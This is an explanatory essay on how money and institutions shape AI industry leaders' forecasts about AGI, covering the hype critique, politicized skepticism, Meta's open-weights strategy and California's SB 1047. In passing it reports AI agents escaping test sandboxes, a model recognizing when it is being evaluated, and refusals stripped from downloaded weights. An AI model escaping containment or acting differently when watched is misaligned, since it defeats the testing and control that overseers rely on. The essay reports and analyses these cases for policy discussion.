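# Commercial and institutional incentives behind industry skepticism of near-term AGI

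## The charge of self-interest and how it applies to both sides

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable work. People in the AI industry disagree about when it will arrive, whether current methods can produce it, and whether the term is precise enough to use at all. Many of them have a financial stake in the answer. Critics have long claimed that executives who forecast AGI within a few years do so to raise capital, attract staff or steer regulation. Other industry figures say AGI is far off or dismiss the idea, and some of them also benefit when investors, customers and lawmakers agree with them.

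In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. People with short timelines think AGI is already here or a few years away. People with long timelines think it is at least a decade or so away, or that current methods will never produce it. "Current methods" mostly means large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn chiefly by predicting text and that underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some companies release their models with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters a model learned in training and run it. An interested forecast is one made by someone who gains if others believe it, though that person may be sincere and may be right.

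Definitions of AGI vary widely. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, dates the term to 1997, when it meant machines that would work across many domains, unlike the rule-based "expert systems" of the time. A reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, instead defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits. People using different definitions can therefore agree on what a system does and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

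By December 2026 AI could do much of the work that earlier skeptics had placed out of reach. The strongest public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, and *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. The models' reliability lags behind their abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeats and close variants, and most of the errors were failures of visual perception.

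### Three claims that often come together

Industry skeptics tend to conflate three claims, each of which different people profit from: AGI is far off, AGI is a bad concept, and the risk from AI is small. A person can hold any one of these and reject the rest. The AI Now Institute, for example, doubts that AGI is near and thinks that AI already does a great deal of harm. Someone else might expect AGI in three years and expect it to go well.

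Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of the view that AGI is far off. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, and was chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's owner, before leaving to start a company. He considers LLMs a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), a report from a conference in July. A Chinese news report, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (IT之家, 2026), gives his reasoning. A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each roughly a word and about three bytes to store, for a total of roughly 100 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also adds up to roughly 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. His comparison doesn't account for how much a learner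 can extract from each byte, and it doesn't directly apply to models that also train on images and video. Still, investors who find it persuasive have a reason to fund alternatives to LLMs, including LeCun's new company.

LeCun also thinks the risk is small, for a separate reason. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments were entirely preventable and came from leaky, badly designed sandboxes. This argument is about engineering and does not depend on how soon AGI arrives.

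Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has been more inclined to question AGI as a measure of progress. In June 2023 he told *WIRED* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". In early 2025 he said that the real benchmark was a world economy growing at 10 percent, a remark that the AI Now Institute contrasts with the industry's own tests of progress. But in 2026 he defended "superintelligence" as a description of AI, as Quasim (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks*. Two weeks later he called himself "AGI-pilled", at least about the economy, in remarks that Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) reproduces from The Verge. A lot of money depended on the meaning of AGI, because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI contained terms tied to it.

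Arthur Mensch runs Mistral, a French AI company that competes with the large American laboratories. In September 2026 he told CNBC that the American debate over AI safety had been a cover for his competitors' "negligence", and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). Mensch attributes the danger to careless companies rather than to the technology, which is a little different from saying that the risk is small, and his view implies that nobody has a reason to restrain Mistral.

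### The hype critique

The hype critique is the argument that executives predict that AGI is near because the prediction brings them money, talent or influence over regulation. Its proponents usually start with investors. The AI Now Institute argues that AI companies constantly say AGI is close and have made this claim central to their pitch for investment. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that the pitch works because investors may stop asking when a company will turn a profit if it is building humanity's last invention. He thinks this accounts for Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI.

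AI has improved largely because developers used more data and more computing power, and a handful of companies control both. The AI Now Institute says the perpetual promise of imminent AGI keeps money flowing into this way of building AI, and therefore to those companies. The idea of a race, in which another company will build AGI if one does not, adds pressure and gives governments an excuse not to interfere or a justification for helping their own national champions. O'Sullivan adds that other kinds of AI research are starved of resources in the meantime, so the prediction comes true because it attracted those resources.

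O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". Few sellers advertise that their product could kill everyone, but he argues that the warning makes the person who gives it indispensable. In his account, executives present themselves as reluctant guardians of a terrible technology, a role that requires enormous investment and few outside constraints.

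The most concrete evidence for the critique comes from policy documents. Matt O'Shaughnessy's *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked of the US Congress that year. Altman proposed licenses for AI developers, but said that the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". O'Shaughnessy noted that questions about privacy and copyright, which did concern OpenAI's existing products, received little answer. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in the same period covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Europe. European Commission documents from 2021 did not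 list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president repeated the industry's extinction warning in a speech and praised the companies' voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

Regulation can also help the companies that ask for it. Economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage, for instance by making compliance too expensive for newcomers. LeCun made this accusation on October 29, 2023, days before the British government held a summit on AI safety. He wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment", in a post that DailyAI and Futurism both quoted. He told researchers who had warned of extinction, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,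 that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (Love, 2023) reports him as saying that if the lobbying worked, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet", which he called a catastrophe.

LeCun was right that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman wanted regulation. By July 2026 each had published a plan for it, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the three. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block the release of a model, Hassabis wants an industry-funded standards body overseen by the government, and Altman wants an international forum under American leadership. Axios also observed that their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require, while startups and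 open-source developers would find it much harder to qualify. But the rules target the small class of frontier models that these three companies themselves build. Someone who sincerely believed that the most powerful models were dangerous would ask for much the same rules, so the plans are about what one would expect from either self-interest or sincere concern.

Most of the critique has the same difficulty. Critics show that short-timeline claims benefit certain companies, but they say much less about whether the executives believe the claims. Kayser-Bril acknowledges that he has no evidence of a secret agreement, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and pushed it. O'Sullivan weakens his case by going further. He argues that a forecast of AGI in five to twenty years suits the industry because it is near enough to justify investment and far enough away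 to postpone accountability. That range includes long-timeline positions as well as short ones, and if nearly every forecast suits the industry, the fact that a particular one does tells a reader little about the person who made it.

Critics of the industry's motives have also tended to rely on a low estimate of its technology, and that estimate has become less credible. O'Shaughnessy wrote in 2023 that scientific discoveries credited to AI really belonged to the scientists who had recast their problems in a form AI could handle. The AI Now Institute reported with approval the view that AI can only reflect, compress and remix what people have already made. Both claims are hard to reconcile with AI's mathematical results in 2026. The argument about financial motives does not depend on them, though, and the sums involved have grown.

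### What a short timeline is worth

Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its chief executive is among the most prominent forecasters of powerful AI. The company first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. A year earlier, O'Sullivan had been struck by estimates that valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

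Anthropic's spending commitments may matter more than its valuation. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) drew on a securities filing that showed $17 billion in quarterly revenue, an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At the third-quarter rate, those commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. Anthropic can meet them only if its business grows several times over, and investors will pay for that growth only if they expect it. An executive in that position gains a great deal when people believe that AI will soon do most economically valuable work.

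Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, as Fortune reported in October 2026 in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. This counts against the crudest form of the charge, that founders talk up AGI to get rich. But the co-founders can give away that equity and still keep 50.1 percent of the vote on almost every question, so the pledge does little to address concerns about influence.

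Companies whose leaders are more skeptical of AGI have also bet heavily on AI. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. Cloud company leaders who doubt AGI still need their customers to believe in AI, so any skepticism they express is likely to be about AGI or about risk, and seldom about AI in general.

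### Warnings as marketing

The usual reply to the hype critique is that predictions of catastrophe are terrible advertising. LeCun himself now makes this argument, telling Forlini that when Amodei and Altman say AI could kill people, they frighten the public, damage the industry and run "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings are a strategy but concedes that it would be a very unusual one, since even the nuclear power industry always played down the chance or the size of a disaster.

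The behavior of other technology executives supports the reply. Those with the most AI to sell would presumably spread fear if it helped sales, but most have played it down. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Altman also sounded less alarmed once he had a large business to run. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, he was saying that he did not think everyone would go extinct and that things were going to be great.

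All of this counts against the idea that warnings of extinction are a way to sell products to ordinary customers, but it counts less against the idea that they serve companies' interests with other audiences. A legislator who fears AI may write rules that only a large company can satisfy, and an engineer who thinks AGI will decide the fate of the world may want to work where someone is building it. LeCun can therefore call the same warnings a lobbying campaign in 2023 and a marketing disaster in 2026 without contradicting himself, as long as the audience is lawmakers in the first case and the public in the second. The reply also doesn't address the part of the critique about timing, since companies have an incentive to tell investors that AGI is near whatever one thinks of its dangers.

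### The same charge against the doubters

The reasoning behind the hype critique applies to skeptics of near-term AGI as well as to people with short timelines. When LeCun told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that his competitors wanted regulatory capture "under the guise of AI safety", Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI guy* pointed out that his own approach to regulators was to tell them that AI was not impressive enough to need new laws. Meta, his employer at the time, gave away the weights of its models and stood to lose from rules against doing so. An accusation of regulatory capture is itself an attempt to influence regulation, and the person making it usually favors one side.

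*Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, a 2018 paper by Seth Baum, distinguishes intellectual skepticism, which aims to understand the question better, from politicized skepticism, which is expressed publicly for another purpose, such as preventing regulation. Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies extreme risks, acknowledges that a single statement can have both motives. He was writing about superintelligence, but he considered AGI a likely step toward it. He expected that a company might cast doubt on whether superintelligence was possible at all if that seemed the best way to avoid regulation.

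The tobacco industry is the model for politicized skepticism. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss findings that linked smoking to cancer. According to Kayser-Bril, they decided to ask for more evidence rather than dispute the findings. They did not need to prove that cigarettes were safe as long as officials and the public thought the science was too unsettled to justify a law. Other industries later used the same method against research on acid rain, global warming and the effects of industrial chemicals on the nervous system, and Baum stresses that scientists were never its intended audience.

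Baum's more original point is that skeptics may be protecting something other than profits. AI researchers' grand predictions in the field's early decades failed. In 1973 the Lighthill report criticized the field, and the British Science Research Council slashed its funding. Another slump followed in the late 1980s. Researchers who lived through these "AI winters" had a practical reason to discourage talk of human-level machines, since they could lose their grants and standing after another round of broken promises. A professor who calls AGI a fantasy may be protecting a department, even when no company is involved. Baum saw something similar in nanotechnology, where visions of molecular machines embarrassed people who worked on ordinary small-scale materials.

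In 2018, Baum looked for politicized skepticism about superintelligence and found only hints of it. Skeptics were not running advertising campaigns and mostly did not attack the scholars they disagreed with. One who had compared a philosopher to Donald Trump apologized. The clearest hints came from academics who seemed anxious about their field's reputation. A few corporate leaders, including Zuckerberg, had also voiced doubts that would be convenient for a company under public pressure, though Baum treated talk of their motives as conjecture. He cited a survey of 45 AGI projects in which only two dismissed concerns about the technology's risks. The other projects did not necessarily take those risks seriously, and Baum warned that a parent company might profess doubts that its own researchers did not share, as ExxonMobil did about climate change.

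Baum also listed conditions that would make politicization more likely. The most important was a threat to profits. In 2018 he could not say how profitable AGI research would be, but now a single company that pursues it takes in $17 billion a quarter. The threat of restrictions has also become real. Axios counted two occasions in the summer of 2026 when the US government stepped in to limit or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. A second condition was that the experts best placed to settle the question would be the people building the technology, and most of the people in this debate, including LeCun and Amodei, are still building it. Baum thought doubt could spread further here than it did for tobacco because some of the companies involved also run the platforms and search engines where the public reads about AI.

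The tone has also changed. In October 2026 LeCun called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy", and described effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk, as "super toxic". By Baum's standard, this looks more like politicized debate than anything he found in 2018. But angry people can be sincere, and critics such as O'Sullivan, who dismisses Anthropic's caution as "safety theatre", are similarly harsh.

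Other conditions hold only in part. Baum thought doubt about superintelligence would last because nobody could run the decisive experiment. That is still true of whether such a system would be dangerous, but less true of what current methods can do, since claims about that are now publicly disproved within a year or two. As Baum said, the motive to protect the field's reputation should be weak in a boom, but it would strengthen if the crash that worries the Bank of England happened.

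The tobacco comparison is also limited because cigarette companies took a common position, while AI companies are divided. Some ask for regulation and warn of disaster, and others say the warnings are overblown. Baum allowed for this too, suggesting that a company might express concern to look responsible, much as polluters advertise their love of nature, or might praise its own safety while casting doubt on its rivals'. Mensch's complaint about negligent competitors would fit the last description, but it could also be his honest opinion of OpenAI's security.

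### A test for each incentive

Critics can find a self-interested motive for almost anyone in the industry, so pointing to one settles little. Three questions make the charge more precise, and they apply equally to people who say AGI is near and people who say it is far.

To test a charge of self-interest, one asks who gains if listeners believe the statement, and how. "Meta benefits from skepticism" is too vague to check. A reader can check each step of a more specific claim, such as "A rule against releasing open weights would block Meta's strategy, and fewer lawmakers will support such a rule if they think the danger is remote." The gain may go to the speaker, an employer, a research field or a country, and their interests can conflict.

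One way to test a charge of self-interest is to identify which audience the speaker must persuade in order to benefit. Investors, legislators, customers, recruits, grant committees and the other party to a contract want different things. A claim made to an audience that cannot deliver the benefit is weak evidence of a motive. The dispute over whether warnings of catastrophe are marketing shows this.

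The most informative test of a charge of self-interest is whether the person's position changed when their incentives did. LeCun's record shows why this test is useful but hard to apply. He accused rivals of regulatory capture in 2023, while he worked at Meta. He did so again over Anthropic's report of a cyberattack carried out by AI, when he was reportedly preparing to leave Meta, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. In October 2026 he was still criticizing the same executives from his own startup. His position outlasted the job, which suggests that Meta's interests did not produce it. However, his startup also benefits from his views, as Meta did, so he has not yet held them against his own interests.

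A change of position is also hard to interpret. Nadella went from being unworried about AGI to calling himself "AGI-pilled" in a little over three years. Microsoft's interests and AI's abilities both changed during that time, and either could explain his shift. Separating the two explanations means looking closely at the dates and comparing the speaker with people who saw the same evidence and had nothing to gain.

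## Open-weights strategies and the gain from treating risk as distant

Meta is a good case for comparing when a company changed its release policy with what it said about AI at the time. It changed the policy twice in 2026, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his views on the future of AI before and after. If giving models away creates a motive to call AGI distant, that motive should show in what he wrote.

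### Why a company gives a model away

Two products are complements when a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. In 2002 the programmer Joel Spolsky observed that successful software companies try to make their products' complements as cheap as possible. AI models complement many products. A cloud company rents out the machines that run them, a chip maker such as Nvidia sells to everyone who trains or hosts them, and Meta uses them to run Facebook and Instagram.

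A price collapse would affect Meta very differently from a company that sells models. Meta's advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. Anthropic's $17 billion a quarter depends on selling access to Claude. If free models halved the price of AI, Anthropic could lose a large part of that income, while Meta would lose very little and might save money on its own tools.

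Free weights push prices down because anybody with enough hardware can sell the same model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven companies that offered Muse Spark Open, a large model, to developers on the day of its release in October 2026. They all sell the same weights, so they compete mainly on speed and price, and the price tends toward the cost of running the machines. A closed laboratory with a model of similar quality then has to charge about as little or offer something better. Meta also gains when outside developers adapt their software to its models and to PyTorch, a programming toolkit that originated at Meta, because Meta can use their improvements.

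Zuckerberg has been fairly open about Meta's commercial reasons for releasing its models. In July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, then its largest model, he published a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Apple's iPhone rules had constrained Meta's apps and that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He added that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing them cost Meta less than it would cost a closed developer. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reports a less flattering account from doubters, who said that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to blow the field open. The two accounts are compatible, and Meta benefits under either.

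"Open" also covers a range of license terms. Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters and carries the permissive Apache 2.0 license, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and carries Meta's own license. Its "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free, which leaves Meta room to charge other developers.

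### Why safety rules threaten this strategy most

A company that keeps its weights private can later cut off a customer, patch a weakness or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies on machines the developer does not control.

Meta's own safety work shows how much protection a company gives up by releasing a model's weights. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, judged that the first Muse Spark probably reached Meta's "high risk" category for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added systems to detect persistent malicious users, and set up long-term monitoring of potential attackers. The refusals are part of the weights, but detection and monitoring happen on Meta's servers. A person who downloads an open model therefore avoids both, and can often remove the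 refusals with some further training.

Two kinds of law are especially awkward for an open-weights company. One makes developers liable for later misuse, including misuse of copies that the company can neither monitor nor switch off. The other applies only to the most capable models, which are the releases that do most to lower rivals' prices, since a weak free model puts little pressure on the price of a strong paid one.

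Open-weights developers gain when legislators believe AGI is distant, because that belief weakens the case for restricting releases now. Suppose a legislator thinks that models dangerous enough to justify restrictions are fifteen years away. A restriction passed now would burden fifteen years of harmless releases and prevent little that a later law could not. If the legislator instead thinks such models are two years away, waiting might mean that their weights are already public when the law takes effect.

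The weak step in this argument is the inference from distant AGI to distant danger. A model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network without matching people at most work. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity before safeguards, and that finding did not depend on how close the model was to AGI. A skeptic who is right about AGI still has to address misuse. The forecast therefore helps an open-weights company only with people who treat the timing of AGI and the risk of misuse as the same question.

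### Meta's statements and Meta's releases

Zuckerberg doubted the danger long before Meta had weights to protect. His 2016 dismissal of takeover fears came seven years before Meta released the first Llama model, so the Llama strategy cannot have caused that opinion. (Meta had other reasons to prefer a relaxed public, as any large technology company does.)

Mark Zuckerberg was already talking about AGI before any retreat from openness. In January 2024 he announced that Meta's long-term goal was to build general intelligence and release it openly, if it could do so responsibly. That April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing weights if a qualitative change in a model's capabilities made release irresponsible. His letter that July gave no date for AGI. It divided possible harms into accidents, including the catastrophes of science fiction, and deliberate misuse.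 He argued that open models would be safer against accidents because more people could inspect them, and that large institutions with more computing power could hold small malicious users in check.

The tone had changed a year later, when Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 30, 2025) that "developing superintelligence is now in sight" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) took this as a sign that the company might be preparing to pull back from open source. Meta did so the following April with the original Muse Spark, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described as the company's first model without open weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg said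 at the time that the Muse family would also include new open models.

Meta's return to releasing weights in August 2026 does not fit the theory that release policy and forecasts move together, because its forecast did not lengthen. The earlier record does fit, because Meta talked about superintelligence as near and then closed its best model. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter Zuckerberg signed on August 10, expects people to use superintelligence "beyond human capacity" within the next few years. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, so this is a short timeline for both. The letter also calls open source a positive force and promises that Meta will resume releasing some open models soon.

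By mid-October the Muse family looked like this:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Open, Apache 2.0 license |
| Muse Wonder | October 12 | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | October 15 | Open, Meta's own license |

The policy behind the last two rows came from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "because of both safety and capabilities" Meta would generally not open-source its most powerful models. Constantin thinks Zuckerberg had said close to the opposite five weeks earlier, when he told a podcast that it was quite dangerous for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two positions conflict less than Constantin suggests, because Zuckerberg was complaining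 about models that nobody outside a laboratory could use, and Meta did offer Muse Wonder to the public, although without its weights.

Commercial pressures explain the sequence at least as well as changing beliefs about AGI do. The Llama 4 models were poorly received in 2025, and Chinese developers took a large share of downloads while Llama stalled, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*. A company gains less by giving away its models when they no longer attract developers. The cost of building models also rose. PPC Land reports that Meta's capital spending reached $31.08 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $17.01 billion a year earlier, and left free cash flow of only $784 million. That may make it harder to give away the best model, though Wang also gave safety as a reason. Hiring may also have played a part, since researchers who could work anywhere may prefer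 a company that says it will build superintelligence soon.

The August letter also shows that an open-weights company can oppose restrictions without predicting a long timeline. Zuckerberg argues that the worst danger is a single superintelligence in few hands, so he treats wide release as the safety measure. He warns that a policy that slowed American releases by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership, an argument that gets stronger the nearer superintelligence is. He also makes the coming technology sound manageable, describing an agent that plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter and saying he expects AI to produce more employment over time. He no longer holds that AGI is far off, but he still holds something close to the view that the risk is small, two positions that industry skeptics tend to conflate.

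He asks for humility about biology, notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and says Meta should change course if harmful examples begin to appear. That plan is workable for a closed model, but with an open one it would protect people only from later releases, because the model that produced the first harmful examples would still be in circulation. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and that the model met the company's thresholds for release.

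### The fight over SB 1047

California nearly enacted the kind of law that open-weights developers had most reason to fear. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents within 72 hours and keep the ability to shut down any copy they controlled. They also had to take reasonable care that a model would not cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harm on a similar scale, including from a model acting with little human supervision. The state's attorney general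 could sue developers who broke the rules.

The original developer of an open-weights model was responsible for modified copies unless someone else spent more than $10 million adapting it. Training Llama 3.1 had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold, so Meta could expect its next generation to fall under the law.

In its formal objections to the bill, Meta did not discuss when AGI would arrive. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June 2024 that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger open models that small businesses relied on, depend on standards that did not yet exist and add to a patchwork of state rules. LeCun, who was still at Meta, did raise the question of timing. He called existential risk an illusion that a few think tanks were promoting, and said most researchers considered the worry at least premature.

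Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had more varied interests. It had invested in Mistral, which releases open weights, and in many startups that build products on other companies' models. It also owned shares in OpenAI, so it did not simply profit from whatever hurt closed developers. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, its chief legal officer, argued that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary, could shift, and would burden startups, although the $100 million floor spared nearly every startup from direct obligations. His objections don't depend on when AGI arrives either. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had gone much further in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error. That claim, if correct, would hold whenever AGI arrives.

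Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, objected to regulating a technology rather than its uses. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that its maker cannot guarantee which. Ng runs AI Fund, which starts companies that build on existing models, and DeepLearning.AI, which sells courses to people who use them. Both do better when powerful models are cheap and easy to get. He had long held that AGI was remote, and in 2015 he compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His motor argument doesn't depend on that forecast, but it assumes that models resemble motors, which becomes less true as models carry out longer plans on their own.

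The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill's shutdown requirement would deter developers from using open models that might be shut down, that universities would lose access to the models they study, and that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. The final text limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's own control, which answers a good part of the first objection. The second objection is stronger because universities depend on what large companies release, even though no university would have met the $100 million threshold itself. Li had co-founded World Labs, a startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz, and led an institute at Stanford, so she had a stake as both a founder and an academic.

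All four therefore had something to lose, and most of their objections to the bill would stand even if AGI were two years away. The forecast mattered more to many opponents' judgment that the bill imposed real costs now to prevent speculative harms. How speculative the harms were depended on how fast models would improve, so skepticism about progress did affect this argument, though usually no one gave a date. The Muse evaluations suggest that the harms were less remote than the opponents implied, since two years later a developer that had fought the bill could not rule out serious misuse of its own model.

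Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His stated objection was that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it targeted only the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. That is nearly the opposite of arguing that the danger was distant.

Beliefs about AGI timelines don't explain the other positions on the bill well. OpenAI, which kept its best models closed and talked constantly about AGI, opposed the bill and said Washington should write such rules. Anthropic, which also kept its models closed and expected powerful AI soon, said after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who was predicting AI smarter than any person within about two years, supported the bill. His company xAI had released the weights of its Grok-1 model that March. A year later, Andreessen Horowitz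 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both funded Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI laws, which they could both oppose without agreeing about AGI.

### Developers that do not fit the pattern

Open weights do not seem to push companies reliably toward long timelines, since the leaders of Chinese laboratories that release them talk about AGI much as American executives do. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one before two American releases in October 2026. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI and that it might take two, five or ten years. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain and only a step toward superintelligence.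 Alibaba releases the Qwen models and sells cloud computing, so it is almost exactly the kind of company that should profit from giving models away.

These examples are good evidence that the economics of open weights don't require doubts about AGI, but weaker evidence about the political part of the mechanism. A Chinese company faces a different government, and a California liability bill was never the main threat to its plans at home. Ambitious talk about AGI can also help it recruit engineers and win official support. A better test is a company that releases weights, faces American legislators and predicts AGI soon. Meta has fit that description since August 2026. It still argues against restrictions, but it now appeals to the balance of power instead of saying that the risk is distant.

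Companies with closed models also have doubters. Microsoft was selling access to OpenAI's closed models when Nadella played down AGI in 2023. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, told *The New York Times* in 2025 that the technology the industry was building was not enough to reach AGI. Cohere publishes the weights of some models but forbids commercial use of them without a separate agreement, so it isn't trying to make models free. Protecting open weights is not an obvious reason for Frosst's or Nadella's doubt, though they may have other commercial reasons.

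These cases suggest that open weights give a company a reason to resist restrictions, but only sometimes a reason to say that AGI is far off. Whether a developer releases weights is a fairly good guide to its likely view of liability laws, with Musk as an exception, but a much weaker guide to its timeline. The accusation of self-interest fits best where a speaker opposes a particular rule mainly by arguing that AGI is far off. LeCun's comments on SB 1047 come closest to this, though he has kept his view since leaving Meta.

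Closed developers have the opposite incentive. Free models push down their prices, so they gain if legislators fear open weights. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that this was one reason several of them lobbied against open source. The dispute was still going on in July 2026, when, according to PPC Land, a letter from 77 firms led to accusations that Anthropic wanted to ban open-weight models. The signatories included Meta and Nvidia, but also Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models and would seem to gain from such a ban. Their signatures are evidence against the idea that firms divide simply by business model on this issue.

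### A case for openness that needs no forecast

The best arguments for open weights would hold even if AGI were certain to arrive next year. The most straightforward is competition. A business that can download a model does not have to accept a single supplier's prices or terms, and it can keep its data on its own machines. Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, which is expensive equipment for a household but ordinary for a company or a university department.

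Openness also lets outsiders check what a developer says about its model. They can examine the parameters, repeat a safety test or look for hidden behavior without asking permission. Outsiders test closed models too, but the developer can refuse them access. Meta arranged for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine the first Muse Spark. Apollo found the highest rate of test awareness it had observed, meaning that the model often recognized that someone was evaluating it. Defenders also benefit from open models. Zuckerberg wrote in his August letter that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, relied on openly available models to repair vulnerabilities after a security incident.

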